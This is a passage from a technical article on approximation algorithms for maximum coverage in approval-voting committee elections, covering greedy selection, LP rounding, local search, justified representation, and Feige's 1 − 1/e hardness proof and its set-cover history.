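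Greedy selection can do almost as badly without ties. Suppose we replace each voter with 100 voters with identical ballots, and give each rival one additional supporter who approves nobody else. The rivals now have gains of 901, 601 and 401, while X, Y and Z have 900, 600 and 400 at the same stages, so greedy selection must seat all three rivals and covers 1,903 voters. X, Y and Z cover 2,700, so the share is 70.5%. With more copies of each voter, the three additional supporters matter less and the share comes as close to 19/27 as we like.

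*On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and Sentenac, 2026) describes a construction that works for any number of seats k ≥ 2, and credits it to *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978). There are k^k voters, each labelled with a different string of k digits from 1 to k. The best committee has one member for each possible last digit, and each voter approves the member that matches the last digit of their string. These k members cover everyone without overlap. There are also k − 1 rival candidates, one for each of the other positions in the string, and a voter approves a rival if the digit in that rival's position is 1.

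Suppose greedy selection has seated some of the rivals. The uncovered voters are those without a 1 in any of those rivals' positions, and their other digits can be anything. Whether a voter approves a remaining candidate depends on only one of these free digits, so each remaining candidate would cover exactly 1/k of the uncovered voters. Every round is therefore a tie. If the rivals win all the ties, they take k − 1 seats and a member of the best committee takes the last one. Each pick leaves 1 − 1/k of the previously uncovered voters still uncovered, so the final committee covers 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the electorate. With three seats this is again 19 of 27 voters, with four it is 175 of 256, and with five 2,101 of 3,125.

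Every candidate in this construction has k^(k − 1) supporters, so approval totals would not help distinguish the rivals from the best committee's members either.

These elections show the limits of greedy selection only. Anyone who looks at the 27 ballots can see that X, Y and Z cover every voter, and a different algorithm might find them easily. Feige's proof that no fast algorithm guarantees more than 1 − 1/e needs elections in which the best committee is much harder to find.

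### What other fast methods guarantee

Several other polynomial-time methods have been popular alternatives to greedy selection. Some have weaker guarantees, and the best have essentially the same guarantee.

| Method | Guaranteed share of OPT |
|---|---|
| k most approved candidates | 1/k |
| Random committee | k/m on average |
| Swapping one member at a time | k/(2k − 1), just over 1/2 when k is large |
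| Greedy selection | 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, always above 1 − 1/e |
| Linear program followed by rounding | 1 − 1/e |
| Swapping under a modified score | 1 − 1/e |

A random committee includes any given candidate with probability k/m, so each voter whom the best committee covers has at least a k/m chance of getting an approved member. With ten seats and 1,000 candidates, that is 1%. But random choice does well on some of the elections that are hardest for every method. In *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Feige considers elections in which all candidates have equally many supporters, all voters approve equally many candidates, and k is just large enough that k candidates without common supporters would cover everyone. Each voter then approves a k-th of the candidates, so a random committee misses a given voter with probability at most (1 − 1/k)^k. On average it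 covers at least 1 − 1/e of the electorate, even though it ignores the ballots. Feige reports that guaranteeing a ratio noticeably better than 1 − 1/e on these elections is NP-hard when the numbers of supporters and approvals are large.

#### Solving a linear program and rounding the answer

The linear program for an election is easy to solve, but its solution may give candidates fractions of a seat. These fractions must then be rounded to a real committee without losing too much coverage.

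Let y_c be the fraction of a seat that candidate c holds, and let xᵢ be the extent to which the linear program counts voter i as covered. If each candidate c is drawn independently with probability y_c, the chance of covering voter i is 1 minus the product of (1 − y_c) over all the candidates the voter approves. For a given total of fractions, this chance is lowest when the approved candidates hold equal fractions, so for a voter who approves r candidates it is at least (1 − (1 − 1/r)^r) × xᵢ. The factor multiplying xᵢ is never below 1 − 1/e. The expected coverage is the sum of these chances over all voters, so it is at least 1 − 1/e times the linear program's optimum, which is itself at least OPT.

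Independent draws might seat too many or too few candidates. Pipage rounding, from Ageev and Sviridenko, avoids this. It takes two candidates with fractional seats and moves part of a seat from one to the other until one has a whole seat or none. At least one of the two directions does not lower the expected coverage, and the transfer goes in that direction. The total number of seats stays at k, and each step settles at least one candidate. When no fractions remain, the expected coverage is the actual coverage of a committee.

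In the earlier election with four candidates and six voters who each approve a different pair, the linear program gives every candidate half a seat. If each candidate is selected independently with probability 1/2, each voter has a 3/4 chance of being covered, so the expected coverage is 4.5. Moving half a seat from the second candidate to the first raises it to 4.75, and then moving half a seat from the fourth to the third raises it to 5, which is OPT.

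Feige noted in 1998 that a linear program gives a ratio similar to greedy selection's, but knew of no explicit published proof. Filmus and Ward credit Srinivasan, as well as Ageev and Sviridenko, with algorithms of this type. *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019) uses the same two steps for a related problem in which an element can count more than once, up to a fixed limit.

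Rounding the linear program's solution solves the 27-voter election exactly. X, Y and Z each have supporters who approve no one else, so the program can cover every voter only by giving each of the three a whole seat, which leaves nothing to round. Rounding also has a better guarantee than 1 − 1/e when ballots are short, with a factor of 3/4 if no voter approves more than two candidates.

Some elections are difficult for this method too. Suppose there are nine candidates for three seats, and 84 voters each approve a different trio. In the linear program, giving each candidate a third of a seat covers all 84 voters. Any actual committee misses the 20 voters whose trios lie entirely among the other six candidates, so it covers only 64, or 76%. With more candidates and longer ballots of this kind, the best committee's share falls towards 1 − 1/e, while the fractional solution still covers everyone.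 Filmus and colleagues prove matching limits for this linear program. A proof that compares a committee with the fractional optimum therefore can't guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in general.

Solving the linear program and then rounding its solution also takes more work than greedy selection. According to *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026), the number of rounding steps is proportional to the number of candidates, and each step evaluates the expected coverage twice. For someone who only wants the 1 − 1/e guarantee, greedy selection is the simpler choice.

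#### Improving a committee by swaps

Local search starts with any committee and replaces one member with a candidate outside the committee whenever this raises coverage. It stops when no swap helps. With unweighted voters, it makes at most n swaps, because each swap increases the number of covered voters by at least one.

The final committee can be much worse than the best one. Suppose three incumbents have three supporters each, with no overlap, so they cover nine voters. Three challengers have five supporters each. Every challenger shares one supporter with each incumbent and has two who approve nobody else. The challengers cover all 15 voters. But replacing one incumbent with one challenger loses three voters, regains one of them and adds two new ones, so coverage stays at nine and local search stops at 60% of OPT. With ten seats, local search can stop at 100 of 190 voters in the same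 construction, about 53%. Averaging over all swaps that bring in a member of the best committee shows that the share is never below k/(2k − 1). Greedy selection would choose the three challengers, since each adds five voters.

Starting local search from the greedy committee keeps the greedy guarantee, because local search never accepts a swap that lowers coverage. In the 27-voter election, no single swap raises coverage. Replacing R3 with X, Y or Z leaves it at 19, and replacing R1 or R2 lowers it. But swapping both R2 and R3 for Y and Z at once raises coverage to 21, and then replacing R1 with X raises it to 27.

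Filmus and Ward show that larger swaps add little when an election further restricts who can sit together through matroid constraints, which include quotas such as one member per region. With k seats and swaps of up to s members, local search may reach only (k − 1)/(2k − 1 − s) of OPT. For 20 seats and swaps of up to three members, this is about 53%.

Under such quotas, greedy selection's guarantee also falls from 1 − 1/e to 1/2. In an example with the same structure as one of theirs, one seat is reserved for a northern candidate, N1 or N2, and one for a southern candidate, S1 or S2. Of 202 voters, 100 approve both N1 and S2, 100 approve only N2, one approves only N1 and one approves only S1. Greedy selection first takes N1, who has 101 supporters, and then S1, who adds one voter while S2 adds none. This committee covers 102 voters, while N2 and S2 would cover 200. Swapping one member at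 a time doesn't improve it, because either swap the quotas allow lowers coverage to 101.

Filmus and Ward restore the ratio of 1 − 1/e by changing the score that guides the swaps. Their score gives extra weight to voters with several approved members, because these voters stay covered if one of those members leaves. With two seats, a voter with one approved member counts 2/3 and a voter with two counts 1. Starting from N1 and S1, replacing S1 with S2 raises the score from 68 to about 100.7, even though it lowers coverage from 102 to 101. Replacing N1 with N2 then raises the score to about 133.3 and coverage to 200. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) extends the approach from coverage to every monotone submodular score. Without quotas, the modified swaps have no better general guarantee than greedy selection, so they are mainly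 useful when quotas apply.

### Justified representation

A guarantee about total coverage does not determine which voters are left uncovered. With three seats and 100 voters, a committee could cover 64 voters and leave out 36 who all approve the same candidate. Those 36 are more than a third of the voters, so they could reasonably claim one of the three seats.

Aziz and colleagues introduced justified representation to rule this out. It requires every group of at least n/k voters who all approve a common candidate to contain at least one covered voter. The idea is that n/k voters are enough to deserve one of the k seats if they agree on a candidate.

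Greedy selection always satisfies this condition, and Aziz and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose it fails. Then at least n/k voters all approve some candidate c, but none of them is covered when greedy selection ends. So c never got a seat, and in every round c would have covered at least n/k new voters. Greedy selection always picks a candidate who covers the most new voters, so each of its k picks also covered at least n/k. Together the picks covered at least k × n/k = n voters, which contradicts the assumption that the group is uncovered.

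Electing the k most approved candidates has no such guarantee. Suppose k = 3, 200 of 300 voters approve the same three candidates, and the other 100 approve only a fourth. The first three candidates take all the seats, so the 100 voters, exactly n/k, have no candidate they approve on the committee. Greedy selection would give the fourth candidate the second seat.

It is also easy to check whether a given committee meets the condition, even when there are a vast number of groups. We only need to count the uncovered supporters of each candidate outside the committee. The condition fails exactly when one of these counts is n/k or more. Greedy selection would use these same counts, as marginal gains, to fill one more seat.

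The committee with the highest coverage also satisfies justified representation. If it left out n/k voters who all approve c, it would cover at most n − n/k voters, so removing some member would uncover fewer than n/k of them. Replacing that member with c would raise coverage, which is impossible for the best committee. The argument uses a single swap, so it also applies to every committee where one-member local search stops, even if that committee covers little more than half of OPT. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, accordingly treats justified representation as a local form of coverage maximisation. The condition can be very weak on its own. If no candidate has n/k supporters, every committee satisfies it, including one that covers nobody.

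Greedy selection is unusual among methods that fill seats one by one because it always satisfies justified representation. Thiele's proportional method, which counts a voter's second approved member as 1/2, can also fill seats one by one, but Aziz and colleagues report that this version satisfies justified representation only for up to five seats and can fail from six onwards. In their example with ten seats and 1,199 voters, 120 voters approve the same single candidate, just above the required 119.9. Seven other candidates each score 120.5 by adding half-counted approvals from voters who already have a member, and they take the remaining seats. Greedy selection ignores voters who already have a member, so it would give the 120 voters' candidate the fourth seat. Aziz and colleagues prove that any fixed positive weight on a second approved member leads to such failures once the committee is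 large enough.

The weight can be positive if it shrinks as the electorate grows. With n voters, counting a second approved member as 1/n and a third as 1/n² preserves justified representation. If every voter is covered before the seats run out, these weights also make the rule select candidates with many supporters over candidates with none.

Aziz and colleagues also propose a variant for cases where large groups should get several seats. After each pick, it crosses off only n/k of the winner's supporters, rounded up, or all of them if there are fewer. In the 300-voter election, where 294 voters approve c1, c2 and c3, it crosses off 100 of them after each of the first two picks, so these three candidates win all the seats. Monroe's rule gives the same result. The variant still satisfies justified representation, but in this election it leaves six voters uncovered.

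## Feige's proof that no fast algorithm guarantees more

The 27-voter election is hard for greedy selection but not for every method. Feige's theorem applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, including any not yet invented.

### What the theorem rules out

Theorem 5.3 of Feige's 1998 paper states that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates maximum coverage within a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.01, for example, no such algorithm can guarantee 64.3% of OPT.

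The theorem implies that if P ≠ NP, each polynomial-time algorithm falls short on some elections, but these can differ between algorithms. There is no single election on which every algorithm falls short, because for any particular election one could write a program that prints the best committee.

The theorem also covers algorithms that only estimate OPT. If a fast algorithm could always output a number between 64.3% of OPT and OPT, even without naming a committee, then P = NP. Similarly, a fast randomised algorithm with a better ratio would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

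For maximum coverage, guaranteeing about 63% is easy, but guaranteeing any higher fixed ratio is NP-hard, as is finding the best committee. In his later survey of such results, Feige points out that the ratios between 63% and 100% could instead have had some intermediate difficulty. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed 64.3% would make P equal to NP, and then some polynomial-time algorithm would find the best committee too. However, Basu and Sabin note that a proof that P = NP need not supply a method fast enough to use.

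### A short argument from set cover

Feige's paper is mainly about set cover. Greedy selection, run until everyone is covered, uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets. Feige proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for any ε > 0, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The limit for maximum coverage follows quickly from that theorem.

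Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always covers at least 70% of OPT. Take a set cover problem in which some k sets cover all n voters. If we don't know k, we can try every value from 1 to n.

(2) Run the algorithm with k seats. Since OPT = n, it covers at least 70% of the voters.

(3) After we remove the covered voters, the same k sets still cover all the remaining voters, so a second run covers at least 70% of them.

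(4) After j runs, at most 0.3^j × n voters remain. This bound falls below 1 after about ln n / ln(1/0.3) ≈ 0.83 ln n runs, so no voters remain by then.

(5) Each run uses k sets, so the total is about 0.83 ln n times the minimum. This contradicts the set cover theorem.

With a ratio of exactly 1 − 1/e, each run leaves at most 1/e of the remaining voters uncovered, so the algorithm needs about ln n runs, which does not contradict the set cover threshold. For a million voters, it needs 14 runs, compared with 12 for the 70% algorithm. Any fixed improvement on 1 − 1/e reduces the number of runs by a constant factor, which is enough to beat the threshold when n is large.

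Feige mentions that others, including Guha and Khuller, had made the same observation. But that argument relies on the stronger assumption behind the set cover theorem, and it works only for algorithms that output an actual committee. Feige's direct proof removes both restrictions. It converts a logical formula into an election. If the formula is satisfiable, some committee covers every voter; if it is not, no committee covers much more than 63% of voters.

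### Formulas with a gap

The formulas in the proof are lists of clauses such as "x or y or not z". An assignment sets each variable to true or false, and it satisfies a clause if at least one of the clause's three parts holds. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment satisfies all its clauses.

Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-hard, but the proof needs more than that. An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that satisfies every clause except one, and the election built from it might then have a committee that covers almost everyone. Feige therefore starts from the PCP theorem, which Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved in 1992. (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs".) It implies that, for some fixed δ > 0, the following two kinds of formula are NP-hard to tell apart:

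- satisfiable formulas
- formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a share δ of the clauses unsatisfied

The share δ can't exceed 1/8, because a random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8.

Feige also wants every variable to appear in exactly five clauses. He replaces each appearance of a variable x with a separate copy and arranges the copies in a circle. For each pair of neighbours he adds the clauses "x₁ or not x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂", which are both true only if the two copies have the same value. Each copy then appears once in an original clause and four times in the new ones. He fills up the shorter clauses with dummy variables. These changes shrink δ, but it remains a fixed share however long the formula is. The resulting formula has v variables and 5v/3 clauses.

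### Questioning several provers

The next part of the proof uses an imaginary interrogation, in which a verifier sends each prover a randomly drawn question about the formula and compares the answers. Each prover is a fixed table with an answer to every question it might receive, so its answer cannot depend on the questions the others receive.

In the version with two provers, the verifier picks a clause at random and then one of its three variables at random. Prover 1 receives the clause and gives values for all three variables. Prover 2 receives only the chosen variable and gives its value. The verifier accepts if prover 1's values satisfy the clause and the two provers give the same value for the chosen variable.

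If the formula is satisfiable, both provers can take their answers from one satisfying assignment, and the verifier always accepts. Suppose instead that every assignment leaves at least a share δ of the clauses unsatisfied. Prover 2's table is itself an assignment, so with probability at least δ the verifier draws a clause that the table doesn't satisfy. Prover 1 can satisfy that clause only by departing from the table on at least one of its three variables, and the verifier picks such a variable with probability at least 1/3. The verifier therefore accepts with probability at most 1 − δ/3.

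This is too close to 1 to be useful, since even δ = 1/8 gives 96%. To lower it, the verifier can draw s clauses at once and accept only if every comparison succeeds. A prover sees all s parts of its question before it answers and can make its answer to one part depend on the others, so the probability of acceptance can exceed (1 − δ/3)^s. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, mention a game of Feige's in which the players win two simultaneous rounds with the same probability as one, 1/2. In 1995 Ran Raz proved that the probability of acceptance still falls exponentially with s, to at most 2^(−cs), where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the length of the formula.

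Feige's own system has t provers. The verifier draws s clauses C₁, ..., C_s and one variable from each, called the distinguished variables x₁, ..., x_s. Each prover has a code word of s bits. If bit i is 1, the prover receives the whole clause Cᵢ, and if it is 0, the prover receives only the variable xᵢ. Half the bits of every code word are 1s, and any two code words differ in at least a third of their positions. With three provers and s = 4, the questions could be as follows.

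| Prover | Code word | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0011 | x₁ | x₂ | C₃ | C₄ |
| 2 | 0101 | x₁ | C₂ | x₃ | C₄ |
| 3 | 0110 | x₁ | C₂ | C₃ | x₄ |

Prover 1 gives values for x₁, x₂ and all the variables in C₃ and C₄. Its question doesn't indicate which variable in C₃ or C₄ is distinguished, but the verifier knows, so it can extract the values of all four distinguished variables from each prover's answer. An answer must satisfy every clause in the question.

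### All provers agree, or hardly any two do

Two provers agree if their answers give the same values to all s distinguished variables. Feige distinguishes strong acceptance, where all t provers agree, from weak acceptance, where at least one pair does.

If the formula is satisfiable, the provers can all answer from the same satisfying assignment, so strong acceptance occurs on every draw. If every assignment leaves a share δ of the clauses unsatisfied, even weak acceptance is rare. Any two provers have code words with equally many 1s that differ in at least s/3 positions, so in at least s/6 positions the first prover receives a clause and the second receives only a variable from it. In those positions they play the two-prover game s/6 times at once, and Raz's theorem limits their chance of agreeing. There are fewer than t² pairs, so the probability that some pair agrees is at most t² × 2^(−cs),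 with a smaller constant c than before. For a fixed number of provers, a large enough s makes this as small as we like.

*Can We Break Fine-Grained and NP-Hardness Barriers*, a 2026 paper that reuses this prover system, shows that the bound holds for any formula with three variables per clause. Feige later uses the condition that every variable appears in exactly five clauses, because it makes every question to a prover equally likely.

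### Partition systems

The voters then come from a geometric construction in which coverage is high when the provers agree and low when they disagree.

Suppose 27 points form a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. We can cut the cube along any of its three axes into three parallel slabs of nine points each. Three parallel slabs cover all 27 points, but one slab from each axis covers only 19, because the three slabs miss the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points that have one of the two remaining positions along every axis.

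| Three slabs | Points covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All along the same axis | 27 | 100% |
| Two along one axis, one along another | 21 | 77.8% |
| Each along a different axis | 19 | 70.4% |

Two parallel slabs are enough to raise the coverage from 19 to 21, so the proof needs weak acceptance to be rare. Knowing that the provers rarely all agree would not be enough.

Feige uses the same construction with t positions along each axis and L axes. A point is a list of L numbers from 1 to t, so there are t^L points. Each axis gives a partition of the points into t equal parts, according to the number in that place on the list. The t parts of one partition cover everything without overlap. If we instead take j parts from j different partitions, each part misses a share 1 − 1/t of the points that the others leave uncovered, so together they cover exactly

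1 − (1 − 1/t)^j

of the points. With j = t, this is the share that greedy selection guarantees with t seats, which is why the cube and the 27-voter election both give 19 out of 27.

### Turning answers into candidates

The election has a separate block of voters for every draw the verifier could make. There are 5v/3 clauses with three variables each, which gives 5v choices in each of the s positions and (5v)^s blocks in total. The t^L voters in a block are the points of a partition system with L = 2^s partitions, one for each true/false assignment to the s distinguished variables.

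Each candidate consists of a prover, a question that this prover could receive, and an allowed answer. Nobody approves the candidate in a block whose draw sends the prover a different question. In a block whose draw sends that question, the answer gives values for the distinguished variables, which select one of the 2^s partitions. If the candidate belongs to prover 2, for example, the voters in part 2 of that partition approve it.

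Each axis of the cube would stand for one possible set of values. Provers contribute parallel slabs if they agree and slabs along different axes if they disagree.

Let Q be the number of questions a prover could receive. The committee has k = tQ seats, enough for one answer from each prover to each question.

| In the interrogation | In the election |
|---|---|
| A draw of s clauses and one variable from each | A block of t^L voters |
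| A prover's answer to one question | A candidate |
| One answer to every question from every prover | A committee of tQ candidates |
| All provers agree on a draw | The committee covers the whole block |
| No two provers agree on a draw | The committee covers 1 − (1 − 1/t)^t of the block |

With three provers and s = 4, a formula with 30 variables and 50 clauses produces an election with about 506 million blocks of 43 million voters each, about 1.3 billion candidates, and a committee of 6.75 million seats. The proof needs far larger values of t and s, but they stay fixed as the formula grows. The number of voters is therefore at most a constant times v^s, and the conversion takes polynomial time.

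### A satisfiable formula gives a perfect committee

If the formula is satisfiable, choose a satisfying assignment. For each prover and question, seat the candidate whose answer agrees with this assignment. This fills exactly tQ seats.

In each block, t of these members have supporters, one member for each prover. Their answers all come from the same assignment, so they select the same partition of the block. Each member covers a different part, so together they cover the whole block. The committee therefore covers every voter, and each voter approves exactly one of its members.

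### Otherwise no committee covers much more than 63%

Suppose that every assignment leaves a share δ of the clauses unsatisfied, but some committee with tQ members covers at least 1 − 1/e + ε of the voters. Feige shows that this committee would give the provers answers that agree too often.

(1) A member is active in a block if it has supporters there. Each question comes up in 1/Q of the draws, so each member is active in 1/Q of the blocks. With tQ members, a block has t active members on average.

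(2) If the active members in a block never cover two different parts of the same partition, then j of them cover at most 1 − (1 − 1/t)^j of the block. Each further member adds less to this bound than the one before, so spreading members unevenly across blocks lowers the average. With t = 3, the bound averages 67.9% for a block with two active members and a block with four, compared with 70.4% if both have three. If every block were like this, the committee could cover at most 1 − (1 − 1/t)^t of the voters, which is close to 1 − 1/e for large t.

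(3) To cover more, the committee needs blocks in which two members cover different parts of the same partition. Feige calls such a block good if it also has at most 3t/ε active members. At least a share ε/3 of all blocks must be good. Blocks have t active members on average, so at most a share ε/3 of them can have more than 3t/ε. Even if the committee covers those blocks completely, they account for at most ε/3 of the voters. If good blocks made up less than a share ε/3, they would account for less than another ε/3 of the voters. The committee would then have to cover at least 1 − 1/e + ε/3 of the remaining blocks on average, which is impossible by step (2) when t is large enough.

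(4) Each prover answers a question by choosing at random among the committee members who belong to that prover and question. In a good block, two members cover different parts of the same partition, so they belong to different provers and their answers agree on all the distinguished variables. Each of these two provers has at most 3t/ε members to choose from, so they give these two answers with probability at least (ε/3t)². At least a fraction ε/3 of all draws are good blocks, so some pair of provers agrees with probability at least (ε/3) × (ε/3t)² = ε³/(27t²).

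(5) But the probability that any pair agrees is at most t² × 2^(−cs). The lower bound in step (4) doesn't depend on s, so we can choose s large enough that the two bounds contradict each other. So no committee can cover 1 − 1/e + ε of the voters.

We must choose ε first, then a t large enough for step (3), then an s large enough for step (5). With ε = 0.01, 100 provers are just enough. Then s must be greater than 51/c, and since c is less than 1, each block has more than 100^(2^51) voters. This number is fixed, so it doesn't affect whether the conversion takes polynomial time, but nobody could ever write out such an election. The proof establishes how hard the problem becomes as elections grow without limit, but doesn't identify any election of realistic size that is hard to solve.

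A polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε could decide which kind of formula we started with. We would build the election and run the algorithm. If the formula is satisfiable, the algorithm covers at least 1 − 1/e + ε of the voters, and otherwise no committee can cover that many. Telling the two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard, so P would equal NP.

### Knowing that everyone can be covered does not help

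In the satisfiable case, the best committee covers every voter, so the limit applies even to algorithms that only need to work when full coverage is possible.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees to find, in polynomial time, a committee of k candidates that covers at least 65% of voters, but only when some committee of that size covers all of them. We could run it on the elections in Feige's proof and stop it if it exceeds its usual polynomial time limit. If it finishes in time and its committee covers at least 65% of voters, the formula is satisfiable; otherwise, it isn't. So even this restricted guarantee would imply P = NP.

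The perfect committee in these elections is hard to find even though no voter approves two of its members and all candidates have equally many supporters. Because support is equal, greedy selection and any other method that ranks candidates by approvals start with a tie between all candidates.

A poor result from a fast algorithm is therefore weak evidence that no committee would do better. If the algorithm leaves a third of the voters uncovered, some committee may still cover everyone. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time test can always distinguish an election where some committee covers every voter from one where every committee leaves out more than 36% of them.

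### How the set cover threshold developed

The PCP theorem already implied that there is some ratio below 1 that no fast algorithm can guarantee for maximum coverage, but this ratio was very close to 1. The methods that led to 1 − 1/e came from work on set cover.

Lund and Yannakakis, in *On the Hardness of Approximating Minimization Problems*, proved the first limit for set cover that grows with n. Their proof uses two provers and a collection of sets that includes each set's complement. A set and its complement cover all m points, but a cover without such a pair needs about log₂ m sets, so the ratio is about (log₂ m)/2, or 0.72 ln m. Feige's partition systems replace these pairs with partitions into t parts. The t parts of a single partition cover all the points, but a cover with no two parts from the same partition needs about t ln m parts when t is large, so the ratio approaches ln m.

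| Parts per partition (t) | Limit on the set cover ratio | Share that t parts from different partitions cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 ln m | 75.0% |
| 3 | 0.82 ln m | 70.4% |
| 10 | 0.95 ln m | 65.1% |
| 100 | 0.995 ln m | 63.4% |
| Limit for large t | ln m | 63.2% |

Feige attributes his improvement to the distinction between strong and weak acceptance, which earlier systems with several provers lacked. Using more provers did not always raise the limit. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) describes a 1993 proof by Bellare, Goldwasser, Lund and Russell that used four provers. It needed weaker assumptions than Lund and Yannakakis's proof but gave a smaller limit, (log₂ n)/8 or about 0.18 ln n.

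The set cover proof also needs a stronger assumption, because it can't keep s fixed as the maximum coverage proof can. A set cover has to include every voter, so Feige needs partition systems that grow with the formula, and the chance that two provers agree has to shrink accordingly. He therefore lets s grow in proportion to log log n. The number of blocks, (5v)^s, then grows slightly faster than any polynomial, so the proof has to assume that some NP problems can't be solved even in time n^(O(log log n)).

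Moshkovitz (2015), in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover*, reports that the best limit before her work under P ≠ NP alone was about 0.2 ln n. Some researchers had assumed that set cover required Feige's use of parallel repetition, which produces large elections. She found another way to make agreement rare. She arranges a question's many possible recipients as points in a space over a finite field, where every line has a fixed small number of points. If no single answer is common among the recipients, most lines contain no two points with the same answer. She can therefore ask only the recipients on one random line instead of using Feige's code words.

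Her proof needed an interrogation in which two provers rarely succeed on an unsatisfiable formula and the lists of possible answers stay reasonably short. The 2012 conference version assumed that one existed. Dinur and Steurer then constructed one by taking an earlier system by Moshkovitz and Raz, in which the provers' chance of success was already small, and repeating it in parallel. Nobody had known whether repetition lowers a chance that is already close to zero. Dinur and Steurer proved that if the provers succeed with probability at most ρ in one round, they succeed in r simultaneous rounds with probability at most (4ρ)^(r/4), provided that the second prover's answer leaves at most one acceptable answer for the first.

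The table lists the main limits for set cover, ignoring lower-order terms.

| Result | No polynomial-time ratio below | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lund and Yannakakis | 0.36 ln n | Some NP problems take more than n^(polylog n) time |
| Lund and Yannakakis, randomised construction | 0.72 ln n | The same, even for randomised algorithms that never err |
| Bellare and others, 1993 | Any constant | P ≠ NP |
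| Feige | ln n | Some NP problems take more than n^(O(log log n)) time |
| Dinur and Steurer, with Moshkovitz's reduction | ln n | P ≠ NP |

Combined with Dinur and Steurer's theorem, the short argument about repeated runs shows, assuming only P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a committee with more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage. Feige's direct proof is still needed for algorithms that only estimate OPT.

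Moshkovitz also derived a lower bound on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026) has since refuted the hypothesis.

### The same limit in related problems

Nemhauser and Wolsey showed in 1978 that 1 − 1/e is the best possible ratio for monotone submodular scores in general. Their result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, but it covers only algorithms that learn about the score by requesting its value for one committee at a time. With approval ballots, an algorithm can read every ballot and look for patterns. Feige's theorem shows that, unless P = NP, this extra information doesn't improve the guarantee. Filmus and colleagues nevertheless found that the general problem and the approval-ballot problem can have different limits when the number of seats is a fixed share of the number of candidates.

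*Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems* (2020) extends partition systems to scores in which a voter's second or third approved member also counts for something. It replaces each partition with a collection of sets that covers every point x times. If the sets come from different collections instead, the number that contain a given point approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean x. Coverage is the case x = 1, where a point is in none of the sets with probability 1/e. If a voter could count up to twice, once for each of two approved members, x would be 2 and the limit would rise to 1 − 2/e², or about 73%.

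## What small committees, more computing time and extra seats change

Feige's theorem applies to polynomial-time algorithms and committees whose size grows with the election. Many committees have only five or ten seats, though, and someone who wants better coverage than greedy selection guarantees may be able to use more computing time or add a few seats.

### Trying every committee

If the number of seats is fixed, we can score every committee in polynomial time and keep the best. With 50 candidates and five seats, there are only 2,118,760 committees. For the times below, we again assume a machine that scores a billion committees a second.

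| Candidates | Seats | Possible committees | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2,118,760 | 2 milliseconds |
| 200 | 5 | about 2.5 billion | 2.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 8.3 trillion | 2.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 2.6 × 10^23 | 8.3 million years |

An integer-programming solver can skip many committees, but how many depends on the ballots. In the 27-voter election, the linear program alone finds X, Y and Z. In the election with nine candidates and a voter for every trio, the linear program's upper bound of 84 voters is so far above the best coverage of 64 that the solver has to fix several seats before it can rule out any committees. So we can't predict from the number of candidates alone whether a solver will finish.

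### Time that is exponential only in the number of seats

Trying every committee takes up to m^k steps, so an extra seat can multiply the time by m. With a running time such as 2^k × N², where N is the input size, an extra seat would only double the time. An algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in k if it takes at most f(k) × N^C steps, where f can be any computable function but the exponent C doesn't depend on k.

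Some NP-hard problems have such algorithms. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives the example of vertex cover, where the task is to choose k road junctions that together touch every road. Any untouched road needs a junction at one of its two ends, so we try each end in turn and repeat. Choosing k junctions this way creates at most 2^k branches, which is about a million for 20 junctions, regardless of the map's size.

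Finding the best committee probably has no FPT algorithm. The evidence comes from a hierarchy of problem classes, FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] and so on, which most researchers believe are distinct. W[1] contains the problems that one can translate into Clique, the question of whether a network has k people who all know each other, and W[2] contains those that one can translate into set cover with k sets. These translations must run in FPT time, and the new k may depend only on the old one. The earlier proof from Exact 3-Cover does not meet the condition on k, because it sets k to n/3. But set cover with k sets is the question of whether k candidates can cover everyone, so finding the best committee is W[2]-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in W[2].

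A direct translation from Clique shows where the difficulty comes from. Take k copies of the network, and let each person in each copy be a candidate. The voters are of two kinds:

- For each copy, one voter approves everyone in it. A committee of k that covers all these voters has exactly one member from each copy.
- For any two copies, and any person u in the first and v in the second who are strangers or the same person, one voter approves everyone in both copies except u and v. Given one member from each copy, this voter is uncovered only if u and v both have seats.

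A committee of k therefore covers everyone exactly when its members form a clique, meaning k different people who all know each other. Because the committee and the clique are the same size, an algorithm that quickly found the best committee for small k would find cliques of that size about as quickly.

Skowron and Faliszewski also consider what happens when other quantities are small.

| Quantity assumed to be small | Difficulty of the problem |
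|---|---|
| Seats | W[2]-hard |
| Voters the committee must cover | FPT |
| Voters it may leave out | NP-hard even if the number is zero |
| Seats and voters left out, together | W[2]-hard |

The only easy case is a committee that needs to cover just a few voters, which, as they remark, is hardly an appealing setting.

### Whether more time could beat 63%

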